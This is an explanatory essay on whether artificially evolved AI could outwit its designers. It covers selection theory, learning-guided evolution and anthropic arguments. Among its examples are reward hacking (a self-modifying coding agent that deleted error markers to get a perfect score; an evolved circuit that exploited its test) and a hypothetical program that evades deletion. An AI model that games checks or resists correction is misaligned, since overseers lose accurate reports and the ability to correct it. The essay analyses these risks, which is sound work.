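# Could a machine intelligence outwit its designers by evolving in an open environment?

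## The claim, the reply to it, and the terms both use

Artificial evolution means producing machines or programs through copying, variation and selection instead of designing them part by part. Computer scientists and biologists have long discussed whether it could produce intelligence. The strongest version of the idea is a warning that a brain-like machine could become more intelligent than anything its makers could design, and then outwit them, if it copied itself with variation and underwent selection in an open environment. The usual reply is that superhuman machines are too far off to matter.

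In *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* (2022), the geneticist Walter Bodmer recalls a meeting at which the biologist Joshua Lederberg and two founders of AI research, Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, tried to persuade him that computers would evolve into humanity's successors. *Close to the Singularity* (1995), by W. Daniel Hillis, gives an engineer's reason for expecting something similar. Hillis had spent ten years building very large parallel computers and had changed his mind about how to make a machine that thinks. Engineers handle complexity by dividing a machine into parts, assigning a team to each and agreeing on the interfaces between them. Hillis believed this approach could in principle produce a mind but would take three hundred years, partly because the brain is probably not divided so neatly. Evolution had made minds without any such plan, so he proposed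 to run evolution inside the computer. He wrote that something was "coming along after us" and that he found the prospect both frightening and exciting, but he did not predict that it would outwit anyone.

In April 2026 the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels defended the warning in a paper on evolvable AI in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They use the term for AI systems whose components, learning rules or conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution, and they expect such systems soon.

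### Three steps that can fail separately

The claim joins three assertions:

1. A machine can exceed the people who designed it.
2. Evolution in an open environment takes a machine further than design would.
3. The resulting machine could outwit its designers.

A chess program can surpass its programmers at that one task without having evolved. Evolution might take machines further than design does and still level off well below human ability. Outwitting someone does not require superior intelligence, either. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* (2026), a statement by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research on the work of Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates its mammalian hosts with no intelligence at all.

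Two of the words in the dispute need pinning down. "Superhuman capability" can mean performance above the best humans on one task, which chess programs reached long ago, or performance above the best humans across most intellectual work. The reply concerns the broad kind. "Outwit" has three senses:

- **To outperform the designers at a task.** The chess program does this, and its designers are usually pleased.
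- **To satisfy the designers' test without doing what they meant.** The Conversation's *what is superintelligence?* retells a case from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an evolutionary algorithm working on a hardware problem produced a makeshift radio receiver that picked up signals from nearby computers.
- **To act against the designers' wishes and avoid correction.** A program that goes on copying itself after its owners have tried to delete it would be an example.

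The difference between the senses matters in practice because engineers can throw away a circuit that exploited a flaw in their test, but not a system that avoids correction. The warning is serious because of the second case.

### The reply, and what it leaves open

The reply also has two parts, a forecast that superhuman capability is far off and a judgement about priorities, that what is far off does not matter now. *Robot Evolution* (2021), on the ethics of robots that evolve, reports that many people find superintelligence either inherently implausible or at least nothing to worry about in the short run. Bodmer (2022) said that human-level general intelligence was very far from solved and might never be. Iida (2015), in *How We Built a Robot That Can Evolve*, was milder, saying that robots that reproduce and evolve would need careful monitoring but that undue fear of each new development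 could stifle research.

The judgement could be wrong even if the forecast is right. Ignoring a distant danger makes sense if people will see it coming and the remedy works quickly, but much less sense if preparation takes longer than the warning lasts or if nobody can undo the first failure. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, invoke the precautionary principle of the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They also argue that, because some experts think human society could collapse, the only acceptable course is to address the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. The Rio principle does not justify that rule, because it covers cost-effective measures, which means somebody has to weigh the costs, and always following the most alarmed expert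 offers no way to do so.

Even if both parts of the reply hold, it may not answer the claim, because it rests on the assumption that machines can't do harm until they have superhuman capability. *Robot Evolution* argues instead that physical robots with the intelligence of animals could do significant harm through their bodies and numbers, much as ants and wasps achieve together what no single insect could.

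Bodmer argues that computers cannot succeed humans unless they learn to replicate themselves completely without human intervention, and keep improving at it. This is a better objection than saying that such machines are far off, because it names a condition that computers have not met, and people can check whether that is still true.

### Variation, heredity, selection

The biologist Richard Lewontin held that evolution by natural selection rests on three principles, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* quotes in their 1978 wording. Individuals differ from one another (variation). The differences are in some way heritable, so that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble other individuals (heredity). Different variants leave different numbers of offspring (selection).

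Programs can meet all three. Take a hundred short programs that try to put words in alphabetical order. Ninety of them score 1 on a test and ten score 2. A computer now makes the next hundred programs by copying the old ones in proportion to their scores. The better kind gets 10 × 2 = 20 parts out of a total of 90 × 1 + 10 × 2 = 110, so its share rises from 10 per cent to about 18. In general, if *p* is a variant's share of the population, *w* its score and *w̄* the average score, then its share in the next round is

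*p′* = *p* × *w* / *w̄*.

The ratio of better programs to worse ones doubles each round, from 10:90 to 20:90 to 40:90, and after ten rounds the better kind makes up more than 99 per cent of the population. Each condition is necessary for this result. If the programs had all been identical, or had all scored the same, the test could not have favoured any of them. The gains from one round would have been lost in the next if the copies had not resembled their originals.

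The fitness function here is the scoring rule that people wrote to determine which variants leave copies. In a forest, where nobody wrote a rule, the term means whatever in the surroundings makes some variants leave more copies than others.

After those ten rounds nearly every program scores 2, and none scores 3. Selection can only choose among existing variants, so new ones need another source, which for Hillis was chance. He described starting with, say, a hundred million random sequences of instructions, running them all, and keeping the 10 per cent that came closest to sorting. The survivors exchanged subroutines to produce offspring, with a few mutations, and the cycle repeated. Each generation took a few milliseconds. He ended with a program that sorted perfectly and more efficiently than anything he could have written by hand. In Web of Stories' *Recreating evolution inside a computer*,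 an interview recorded in October 2016, he said that he could see every line of such programs and still could not explain why they worked.

Hillis used evolution to surpass his own ability at one narrow task, sorting. Sorting suits the method unusually well because a computer can quickly check whether a list is sorted, but nobody has a comparable test for general intelligence.

A second difficulty is that Lewontin's principles don't include intelligence, or improvement of any kind. Variants spread by leaving more copies, sometimes for mundane reasons. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* lists a case in which two variants have the same average number of offspring, but the population evolves because one reproduces twice as fast. Anyone who expects evolution to produce a brilliant machine has to explain why brilliant variants would leave more copies than those that reproduce quickly or need few resources.

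### Brain-like machines and open environments

A brain-like machine consists of adjustable connections and learns during its working life. The standard example is an artificial neural network, in which many simple units pass signals to one another and a number sets the strength of each connection. Learning strengthens or weakens connections in whichever direction increases reward, as the World Economic Forum's *Could evolution be smarter than we thought?* (2016) explains. A population of such machines would change at two speeds, since each machine learns within its lifetime while selection alters what later machines start from. In another part of the Web of Stories interviews, Hillis proposed combining the two by evolving something that builds a program through an adaptive process, with the program then learning from its surroundings.

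He also described the machines' surroundings. A machine begins with a box that has one switch and one light, and has to keep the light on. The box then gains more switches, lights and hidden internal states, until it is as complicated as a video game and, much later, as a simulated human body receiving medicines. Up to this point a person sets the lessons. But Hillis suggested that the boxes might evolve too, becoming inscrutable and hard to control. As the machines improved, the boxes would change and present new problems that nobody had planned. An open environment is one like this, where the designer has not fixed the challenges in advance and the surroundings may change as the population changes. Hillis thought the process might produce an intelligence surpassing the human kind, but when he said so he had not yet started the project, only hoped to.

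Open-ended evolution, meaning evolution that keeps producing new and more complex adaptations without levelling off, is different from evolution in an open environment. An experimenter can set up an open environment, but open-ended evolution may or may not follow. Packard, Bedau and colleagues (2019) wrote in *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* that after decades of research a full understanding of evolution's creative productivity remained out of reach, and the seven of them could not agree on the best way to categorise it. Part of the difficulty is that endless novelty is easy to produce. One model they discuss, by Hintze, keeps generating new entities that are statistically much the same. The claim that evolution would go beyond design requires more useful novelty, and Packard and colleagues concede that "interesting", the field's word for it, is vague and subjective.

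### A scale from designed to evolved

In a designed system, people chose the working parts and can say what each one does. Discover describes conventional robots this way, with circuit diagrams that reduce to individual logic elements and software that people can analyse and understand.

Today's large AI models do not fit that description. People design the training procedure, including the layout of the network, the collection of examples and the measure of error or reward. The network starts with more or less random connection strengths. It produces an output, and a program calculates the error and works out whether slightly raising or lowering each strength would have reduced it. The program then adjusts all the strengths slightly in those directions, a method called gradient descent. After an enormous number of repetitions, the network contains billions of connection strengths that nobody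 wrote. A language model learns in this way to predict the next piece of a text, and further training rewards the answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes reasoning systems, which spend extra computing power on intermediate steps before answering, and AI agents, which act in the world with limited human oversight. Training sets the connection strengths in these systems too.

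Gradient descent is not evolution in Lewontin's sense either, because it works on a single network with no population of rivals and calculates its changes instead of trying them at random. Selection happens outside this process, when researchers try many layouts and settings, keep the ones that work and build on them. Hillis made this point about a program that plays the board game Go. A person had adjusted the number of layers and the other settings, the program had learned the rest, and Hillis wanted evolution to take over the adjusting.

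"Designed" and "evolved" are therefore two ends of a scale, on which four methods stand in this order:

| Method | Source of the working parts | Source of the standard for success | Who controls copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written code | Programmers write them | People | People |
| Gradient training | Calculated adjustments to connections | People write the measure of error or reward | People |
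| Selective breeding | Variation and selection | People set the fitness function | People |
| Unsupervised selection | Variation and selection | The surroundings | Nobody |

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry call selective breeding of AI the breeder scenario and unsupervised selection the ecosystem scenario. Others call these domestication and going feral. Researchers dispute how close current AI has come to the ecosystem scenario. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, add that the distinction will be hard to use in governance until someone defines measurable thresholds for it.

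A single line is a simplification. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), the philosopher Maarten Boudry quotes the summary of a paper he wrote with Simon Friederich, which treats processes as more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. A process becomes less Darwinian the more that intelligent agents direct it from the top down. But it can be more Darwinian on one dimension than on another. According to the HUN-REN statement, evolvable AI could inherit what earlier versions had learned and improve itself by design, without waiting for lucky mutations. If such a system also copied itself with nobody in control, its variations would be purposeful even though its selection was entirely wild.

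The scale also makes the assertion about evolution and design harder to establish than it was in 1995. Hillis compared evolution with engineering that designs a machine one part at a time, and by that comparison evolution looked like the only practical route to a mind. Since then, gradient training has produced systems too complex for any team to write by hand, without breeding generations of programs. What struck Hillis most about his sorting programs was that they worked though he could not explain how, and the same is true of trained networks and their makers. Supporting the assertion now requires showing that evolution in an open environment can go further than trained networks, because outperforming hand-written code is now only weak evidence.

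Each assertion needs different evidence. Theory can show whether anything prevents a machine from exceeding its designers. The natural record shows that a process with no intelligence of its own once produced human minds, but not how often or how quickly to expect such a result. Experiments with self-copying programs, learning agents and AI code that modifies itself test whether evolution in an open environment works better than design. The evidence on outwitting includes case reports of evolved systems, which show how a machine can pass a test without doing what its designers meant. Observing AI in use is the way to learn whether systems avoid correction outside the laboratory and whether people still control their copying. Forecasts estimate how far off superhuman capability is, but they cannot settle whether a distant danger deserves attention now, because that depends on how long preparations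 would take and how much they would cost.

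## Theory: how a machine could come to exceed its designers

Ada Lovelace made the oldest objection to the claim in 1843. She wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed, could originate nothing and could do only "whatever we know how to order it to perform". If that is true of every machine, no machine will exceed its designers except by working faster or for longer.

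The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) thought the objection that machines can't surprise us rested on a fallacy, the assumption that a person who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict from its replies how it would answer a new number. So people can write rules without knowing what the rules will produce. This refutes the objection, but it doesn't show that a machine can be more intelligent than its maker, because a random-number generator is also unpredictable and has no intelligence.

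Turing's better answer was about labour. He guessed that a machine would need at most about a billion binary digits of storage to pass for a person in conversation. At his own rate of about a thousand digits of program a day, sixty people would need fifty years to write that much, provided they threw nothing away. He proposed instead to write a program for a child's mind, which he hoped would be simple, and then educate it. He didn't expect anyone to get the child right at the first attempt, so an experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, alter it and try again.

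Turing himself drew the parallel with evolution. The structure of the child machine corresponds to hereditary material, changes to it correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement corresponds to natural selection. He expected the method to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause can often think of a mutation to fix it. This is an early version of the breeder scenario, in which a person decides which variants survive. The person need not understand the variants, however, and Turing expected the teacher of a learning machine to be largely ignorant of its inner workings. In a 1948 report, he had already compared crediting a machine's maker for its intelligence to crediting a teacher for a pupil's discoveries.

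He also noticed that a pupil who learns only from rewards and punishments cannot receive more information from the teacher than the number of rewards and punishments allows. A hundred pass-or-fail verdicts carry at most a hundred bits. If a machine taught this way ends up knowing much more than that, it got the rest from somewhere other than the teacher.

In a 1952 article, *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?*, the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby argued that it could. The machine draws its ways of playing from a source of random variation and keeps the ones that win, so its designer has to know what counts as winning but not how to win. Chance can easily supply the candidates, and the rules of chess handle the hard part, which is selecting among them. Outplaying the designer is a limited victory, though. Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning*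 (1950) had already granted that a chess machine might well defeat the person who programmed it, but added that a sufficiently annoyed designer could easily weaken its play.

### Wiener, Samuel and von Neumann

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* in 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener pointed out that nobody can play draughts by working through every possible sequence of moves. Game-playing machines rely on incomplete evaluations of the position, as strong human players do. A machine that revises its evaluations from experience can therefore become a better player than the person who programmed it, as a draughts program by Arthur Samuel of IBM had done. Wiener worried that such machines, if used for more important tasks, might act so fast that people would discover they had given the machine the wrong purpose only when it was too late to interfere.

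Samuel published a refutation in the same journal later that year. He argued that a machine has no will of its own and produces nothing that people have not put into it. In his view, any aims it seems to have are the programmer's or follow from the programmer's aims by rules the programmer wrote.

Samuel's reply repeats Lovelace's objection, although his own program could beat him. He was right that the program was not magical, but the results that "follow from" a program's rules include those the programmer did not foresee, which were the ones that worried Wiener. The reply is stronger against the idea of a machine that resists correction, since Samuel's program had no means of resisting and no rule that would lead it to do so. It is less reassuring about machines that have richer rules and can act on more things.

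John von Neumann, who worked on the theory of self-reproducing machines in the late 1940s, showed how a machine could build another as complex as itself. This answered a more mechanical version of the objection. A machine that builds another must contain the plans for it as well as the tools, so the offspring would seem to have to be simpler than the parent, just as products are simpler than the factories that make them. Von Neumann's design combines a constructor that builds whatever a written description specifies, a copier that duplicates descriptions, and a controller that operates the two in the right order. When this assembly is given a description of itself, the constructor builds a second assembly, the copier duplicates the description, and the controller hands the duplicate to the new machine, which can then do the same.

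If the description also includes the plan of an extra device, the machine builds a copy of itself with the device attached, which is more complicated than the original. If chance alters the device's plan, the descendants inherit the change. That gives variation and heredity, and selection would follow if some devices helped their owners reproduce more than others did. Von Neumann concluded that machines above a certain threshold of complexity can build machines more complex than themselves, while those below it can build only simpler ones.

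Turing similarly compared most minds to an atomic pile below critical size, in which a disturbance dies away. A few minds, he thought, respond to one idea with a whole theory, and he asked whether a machine could be made to do so. He admitted that this was a recitation "tending to produce belief" rather than an argument. Von Neumann's construction is an argument, and it answers Bodmer's objection about self-replication in principle, since complete self-replication involves no contradiction. It leaves open whether anybody will build such a machine. It also concerns complexity rather than intelligence, and an extra device that makes a machine more complex can be useless.

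### When keeping improvements works

Nothing so far rules out a machine exceeding its designers, but the search for one that does may take longer than the universe will last. Whether it takes that long depends mostly on how the test scores each attempt.

Suppose the task is to find the one correct setting of 100 on-off switches. There are 2^100 settings, about 1.3 × 10^30, so blind guessing takes about that many trials. A computer that tried a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years.

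Now let the test report how many switches are right. The computer keeps its best setting so far and copies it, with a 1-in-100 chance of flipping each switch, and it adopts the copy if the score is no worse. Say *k* switches are still wrong. The chance that a copy corrects exactly one of them and leaves everything else alone is about *k*/(100*e*), where *e* is roughly 2.718. (The *e* appears because the other 99 switches all stay as they are in about one copy out of *e*.) An improvement therefore takes about 272/*k* trials, or five or six when fifty switches are wrong and 272 when only one is. Adding up all the waits gives roughly

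*e* × *n* × ln *n*,

where *n* is the number of switches. For 100 switches that is about 1,250 trials. Nothing about the switches has changed. The whole difference comes from rewarding partial success and building on it, which biologists call cumulative selection.

Selection can produce a machine that exceeds its designers when they can recognise success, or at least progress, more easily than they can achieve it. The switch example doesn't meet this condition, because whoever wrote a test that counts correct switches already knew the answer. Hillis's sorting problem does, because a person can check that a list is in order without knowing the best way to sort it. So does chess, because checkmate is easy to recognise.

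This advantage depends on credit for partial success. If the test gives credit only when all 100 switches are right, a setting with 99 correct scores the same as one with none. The computer then has nothing to build on, and the number of trials rises from 1,250 back to 2^100. *How morphological development can guide evolution* (2017) describes a string that has value only when it matches its target perfectly, and concludes that evolution is then no better than random search. Researchers have tested the effect of intermediate rewards with Avida, a system of self-copying programs. Most real problems lie somewhere between rewarding every improvement and rewarding only a perfect answer, and nobody knows where a task such as general intelligence lies.

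The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, show that no search method beats any other when results are averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to the settings, with equal weight for each. This average is equivalent to scoring each of the 2^100 settings independently at random. One setting's score then carries no information about its neighbours' scores, so altering the best setting slightly works no better than picking a new one at random. The theorems can therefore look like a general argument against evolution here.

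The averaging is also the theorem's weak point, because almost all of those score tables are noise, and nobody wants a machine that is good at them. *How to Shift Bias* (Turney, 1996) discusses the corresponding result for learning programs. Every such program has a bias, which is whatever besides the data leads it to one answer rather than another, and no single bias suits all circumstances. Programs that change their bias as they learn are still subject to the theorem, but they have done well across a wider range of real conditions than programs with a fixed bias.

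So the theorem does not rule out a machine that is better than people at every problem people care about. But it challenges the claim that evolution in an open environment goes further than design. Evolution has no general advantage over gradient training or engineering, so anyone who thinks it has one in practice must explain which features of real problems favor evolution.

One possible answer is that evolution can change the variation it selects from. Richard Watson, writing for the World Economic Forum, gives the example of an animal's legs. If the front and hind legs vary independently, becoming taller takes several changes, and an animal with only some of them may be worse off. If the lengths vary together, one change is enough. Past selection can produce that link, and Watson's computer models suggest that the connections between genes evolve by the same principle as neural networks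 learn. A task that used to require several lucky changes at once then becomes a series of small improvements. This would work only for new problems that resemble the old ones, as one would expect from the no-free-lunch theorems.

### What learning adds

Evolution can also reward partial success in a brain-like machine, because the machine can finish by learning during its lifetime what its genes left undone. In 1896 the psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed that learning could guide evolution in this way, without anything an animal learns passing into its offspring's genes. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan built the first computational model of this nearly a century later.

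Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, deliberately chose a hard search problem. Each organism has a neural network with 20 possible connections, and only one of the 2^20 settings, about a million, is any use. Each connection has its own gene, which comes in three forms. One fixes the connection correctly, one fixes it wrongly, and the third, "?", leaves it to learning. The organism learns only by setting its undecided connections at random, up to 1,000 times, and stops if it finds the right combination.

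Turney gives the details of the scoring. There are 1,000 organisms, and in the first generation half of the genes are undecided, a quarter correct and a quarter wrong. An organism that succeeds after *i* guesses has fitness

*F* = 1 + 19 × (1000 − *i*)/1000.

One that never succeeds has a fitness of 1, and one born with everything correct has a fitness of 20. Success at the 500th guess gives 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5. The formula yields these averages for organisms with no wrong genes:

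| Correct genes | Genes left to learning | Chance of success in 1,000 guesses | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 3% | 1.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 62% | 7.9 |
| 15 | 5 | almost 100% | 19.4 |
| 20 | 0 | already correct | 20 |

Without learning, the score is 1 everywhere except at the single correct setting. With learning, each additional correct gene raises the average score, so evolution can approach that setting gradually. Houghton (2024) writes in *Cooperation as well as learning* that learning gives value to a "partial, and otherwise useless" set of genes. Hinton and Nowlan compare the search with learning to looking for a needle when someone tells you that you are getting close.

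Wrong genes disappeared quickly from their population. After 50 generations about 55 per cent of the genes were correct and 45 per cent were still undecided, for an average fitness of about 11.6. The undecided genes persisted partly because going from 15 correct genes to 20 adds only 0.6 to an organism's fitness (see the bottom of the table), since a few guesses are enough to settle five switches. According to Baldwin's idea, instinct should gradually replace learning when learning takes a lot of time or effort and the surroundings are stable. In a later run of 500 generations that Turney describes, the undecided genes did become rarer, though they never vanished.

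Hinton and Nowlan's model became famous for a stronger claim, that evolution without learning could not solve the problem at all. They argued that even if a perfect organism appeared, mating would break up its combination of genes, leaving it on average with fewer than one perfect child. *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution* (Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari, 2014) showed that the claim was wrong. A perfect organism has 20 offspring for every one that an ordinary organism has, and with a random partner about one in 19 of them is perfect, so it leaves slightly more than one perfect child. In the paper's simulations without learning, the correct setting took over the population within 150 generations in 14 of 100 runs.

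That result corrects the claim about spreading, but the correct setting is still just as hard to find. If 1,000 organisms guessed at random for 150 generations, they would make 150,000 tries and have about a 13 per cent chance of hitting a one-in-a-million target. Santos and colleagues calculated that in an infinite population without mating the correct setting would take over within about 15 generations, but an infinite population contains the correct setting from the start.

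Hinton and Nowlan's result also needs qualifying. Their 50 generations came to only 50,000 organisms, far fewer than the million possible settings. But each organism could make up to 1,000 guesses, so the population had as many as 50 million guesses available, and going through the settings one by one would have taken about a million at most. Learning therefore reduced the number of organisms needed, but not the number of guesses. They noted that this matters for animals because a guess is quick and uses little energy, whereas producing a new animal takes far more time and energy. For software the saving could be much smaller, because copying a program may take no more computation than testing it.

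Blind guessing also fails on larger problems. With 100 connections, an organism with half of them correct would have one chance in 2^50 of guessing the rest. Hinton and Nowlan expected better learning methods to strengthen their case. Such methods should do so on problems with some structure, because a network trained by gradient descent does not guess, but its success then depends partly on the problem's structure. Hinton and Nowlan also mention in a footnote that an organism has to recognise success when it finds it. That ability must exist before learning can help, and neither Baldwin's effect nor their model explains where it comes from.

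They argued that animals can't simply write what they have learned into their genes because this would mean working backwards from a finished brain to the genes that would have grown it, which is generally a very hard calculation. Software doesn't need that calculation, because copying a trained network's connection strengths lets the next version start with what the network learned.

### How fast, and towards what

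In a 1991 essay, Farmer and Belin expected artificial organisms to pass on what they had acquired directly and to improve by design instead of by random variation. They thought evolution would then be far faster than in biology, and that control over it could pass from people to the organisms themselves.

Lo and Zhao (2026) try to quantify the acceleration in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*. They start with creatures that must choose between two actions. In each generation, only one action succeeds, determined at random and the same for every creature. The creatures that chose it reproduce, and the others leave no offspring. Let *p* be the probability that the first action succeeds and *f* the fraction of a lineage that chooses it. If the whole lineage always chooses the likelier action, it dies out the first time the other one succeeds. Over many generations, a lineage grows fastest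 when *f* equals *p*.

The cost of getting this wrong, which Lo and Zhao call growth regret, is

*R* = *p* ln(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*)).

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. If the first action succeeds 80 per cent of the time and the lineage splits evenly, *p* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.5, so *R* = 0.8 × ln 1.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.4, or about 0.19. A lineage with that regret is typically about 82 per cent as large as the best possible lineage after one generation, and about a seventh as large after ten.

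The environment then changes, and Lo and Zhao compare how quickly a population recovers under three kinds of evolution. In each case, a small minority already behaves in the way that works best in the new environment.

- **Darwinian.** Nobody changes their behaviour, so the minority has to outgrow everyone else.
- **Lamarckian.** The majority also learns. In every generation it closes a fixed fraction of the gap between its behaviour and the best one, and its offspring inherit the improvement.
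- **Agent-directed.** Before learning, the majority also produces variants of its behaviour, each of which closes a random part of the gap. An outside evaluator picks the best.

In their main example the best behaviour moves from 0.4 to 0.6, the minority is one in 10,000, learning closes 10 per cent of the gap per generation, and a variant can close at most half of it. The average number of generations needed was:

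| Regret remaining | Darwinian | Lamarckian | Agent-directed, 1 variant | Agent-directed, 10 variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

Most of the Darwinian delay is the time a tiny minority takes to become numerous. Lo and Zhao prove that the ranking holds in the long run if learning closes more than a fraction 1 − *e*^(−Δ) of the gap per generation, where Δ is the regret just after the change. Here Δ is about 0.081, so learning must close more than 7.8 per cent. When they reduced the fraction closed to 1 per cent, the Lamarckian population took 223 generations to get down to 1 per cent of its initial regret, while the Darwinian one took 145.

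Adding variants always speeds up progress, but each addition helps less than the last because no variant can close more than half of the gap. An agent that optimizes only for speed should therefore produce as many variants as its resources allow. Lo and Zhao illustrate this with OpenAI's account of using roughly 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. An agent that also counts the resources each variant uses should stop earlier, and should search less when the problem is harder.

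These rankings depend on generous assumptions. Every variant moves in the right direction, and only the distance is left to chance. This removes the difficulty in the example of the 100 switches, which was finding out which changes were improvements. Behaviour is a single number between 0 and 1, the surroundings change once and then stay the same, and there is no mutation. The ability to learn and search never improves, so the model leaves out the feedback that people usually mean by recursive self-improvement. A minority of the population has the best possible behaviour from the beginning, so the model can show how quickly a population reaches a known optimum, but nothing in it could discover a behaviour that its designers had not written down.

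Lo and Zhao's other main result depends less on detailed assumptions. If the evaluator has the wrong target, and learning and search both move towards it, the agent approaches that target exactly as fast as it would have approached the right one, and additional variants only get it there sooner. For example, if the best behaviour is 0.6 and the evaluator's target is 0.3, the true regret of an agent that starts at 0.4 rises from 0.08 to 0.19 while its score improves in every generation. They connect this with the Darwin Gödel Machine, a self-modifying coding agent, one version of which obtained a perfect score by removing the markers meant to detect its errors.

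In the model, natural selection eventually corrects mistaken behaviour, because reproduction depends on what actually succeeds, not on the evaluator's opinion. The minority with the right behaviour keeps outgrowing the rest. Smaller mistakes take longer to correct. With a target of 0.3, a minority of one in 10,000 needs roughly 50 generations to match the rest in number. With a target of 0.5, which is much closer to the correct value, it needs about 460.

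People who breed programs can easily lose even this slow correction. If they copy whichever program scores best on the faulty test, the same test determines both what each program learns and which programs reproduce, so nothing outside the test can correct its errors. The ecosystem scenario would restore an outside check, because programs would spread or fail according to what actually happened to them. But that check would favour whatever behaviour makes a program spread, whether or not its designers wanted it.

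## Evidence from the natural evolution of intelligence

Theory allows a machine to exceed its designers, but it doesn't show how long a search for such a machine would take. Natural selection completed a similar search at least once. Without foresight, it eventually produced people from animals that had no brains. In 1976 the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that this should give engineers confidence, because brains prove that intelligence is possible, just as birds, bats and insects proved that flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane.

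The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set the argument out in three lines:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, mechanically and without miracles.
2. If evolution did so, people can produce AI before long.
3. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

"AI" here means a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, and "before long" means within centuries. "Defeaters" are wars, bans and anything else that stops people from using an ability they have.

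### Testing the premises

Few biologists would dispute the first premise. Chalmers notes that someone could reject it by holding that evolution needed supernatural help or extraordinary luck. Biology gives no reason to believe in supernatural help, but luck is harder to dismiss because people would exist whether intelligence on Earth was almost inevitable or a freak accident.

The second premise assumes that people are better than evolution at producing intelligence because they can plan. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) points out that this premise covers two arguments. The first is that intelligence can't be an extremely hard problem if a blind process solved it, so engineers will probably solve it too, by whatever method. This requires some optimism about engineers, which evolution can't justify. With enough optimism, the argument doesn't need evolution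 at all, since sufficiently clever engineers would solve even problems that evolution had failed to solve. The second argument is that computers will become fast enough to repeat evolution's search.

Only the argument about repeating the search supports the claim that evolution makes a machine more capable than design does. Moravec's comparison with flight is weak evidence against it, because engineers designed aeroplanes rather than evolving them.

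Chalmers also gives a reason to expect machines to pass the human level. If people reach that level by a method they can easily improve, they will soon improve it. Artificial evolution would be such a method, unlike ordinary reproduction, because researchers could refine the algorithm or run it for longer. No known species has gone further than humans, so natural history doesn't directly support this argument. Chalmers concedes that humans might be at a local peak, with no easy path from minds like theirs to better ones, though he finds this implausible. Some limits on the brain apply only to animals, which supports his view. For example, a human brain runs on about 20 watts, while a large data centre can draw hundreds of megawatts, although the extra power helps only if somebody has a design that can use it.

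### What observers can infer from their own existence

The existence of people may be no evidence that intelligence is easy to evolve, because of an observation selection effect. Whether human-level intelligence evolves on most planets that have life or on only one in 10^1000, everyone who evolved and wonders how easily it evolves lives on a planet where it did.

Whether the natural evolution of intelligence is evidence depends on an unsettled problem in philosophy, which Shulman and Bostrom illustrate with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. One of them discovers that her room is among the first ten, and philosophers disagree about how likely she should then think heads is.

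Under the self-sampling assumption, she should reason as if she were chosen at random from everyone who exists. Everyone has a low room number if the coin landed heads, but only 1 per cent of people do if it landed tails, so her low number makes heads 100 times as likely as tails, a probability of 100/101. Under the self-indication assumption, she should also treat her existence as evidence for outcomes with more people. Tails is then 100 times as likely before she sees her room number, and seeing a low number brings the odds back to even.

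The self-indication assumption is almost enough by itself to settle whether intelligence is easy to evolve. If it is easy, 10^1000 times as many planets have observers, so the assumption makes easy evolution 10^1000 times as likely, and no plausible evidence from biology could outweigh that. But the same assumption also makes it certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers like humans, as long as that idea starts with a probability above zero. Shulman and Bostrom grant that such strong conclusions from so little evidence may seem objectionable. Under the self-sampling assumption alone, human existence is no evidence of how hard intelligence is to evolve, so the evidence has to come from other parts of the evolutionary record.

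### Octopuses, crows and apes

Observers will find that the steps leading to their own existence occurred, but this selection effect doesn't guarantee that any of those steps happened twice. It therefore can't explain away convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop the same ability independently.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Crows, whose last common ancestor with humans lived about 300 million years ago, also make tools, and one called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants are a third case, and their last common ancestor with humans lived about 100 million years ago. Something like the change from a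 worm's nervous system to a crow's brain happened several times, so it probably didn't take a freak accident.

Apes are weaker evidence that intelligence evolves easily than they seem. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated only about 6 million years ago, so most of chimpanzees' intelligence evolved once, in ancestors they share with humans. Several lineages independently reached roughly the intelligence of an ape, but only one went well beyond it. Going further may be very hard. Alternatively, the first species to do so may occupy the niche and drive its rivals to extinction, in which case observers would usually find no other species at their level even if reaching it were easy.

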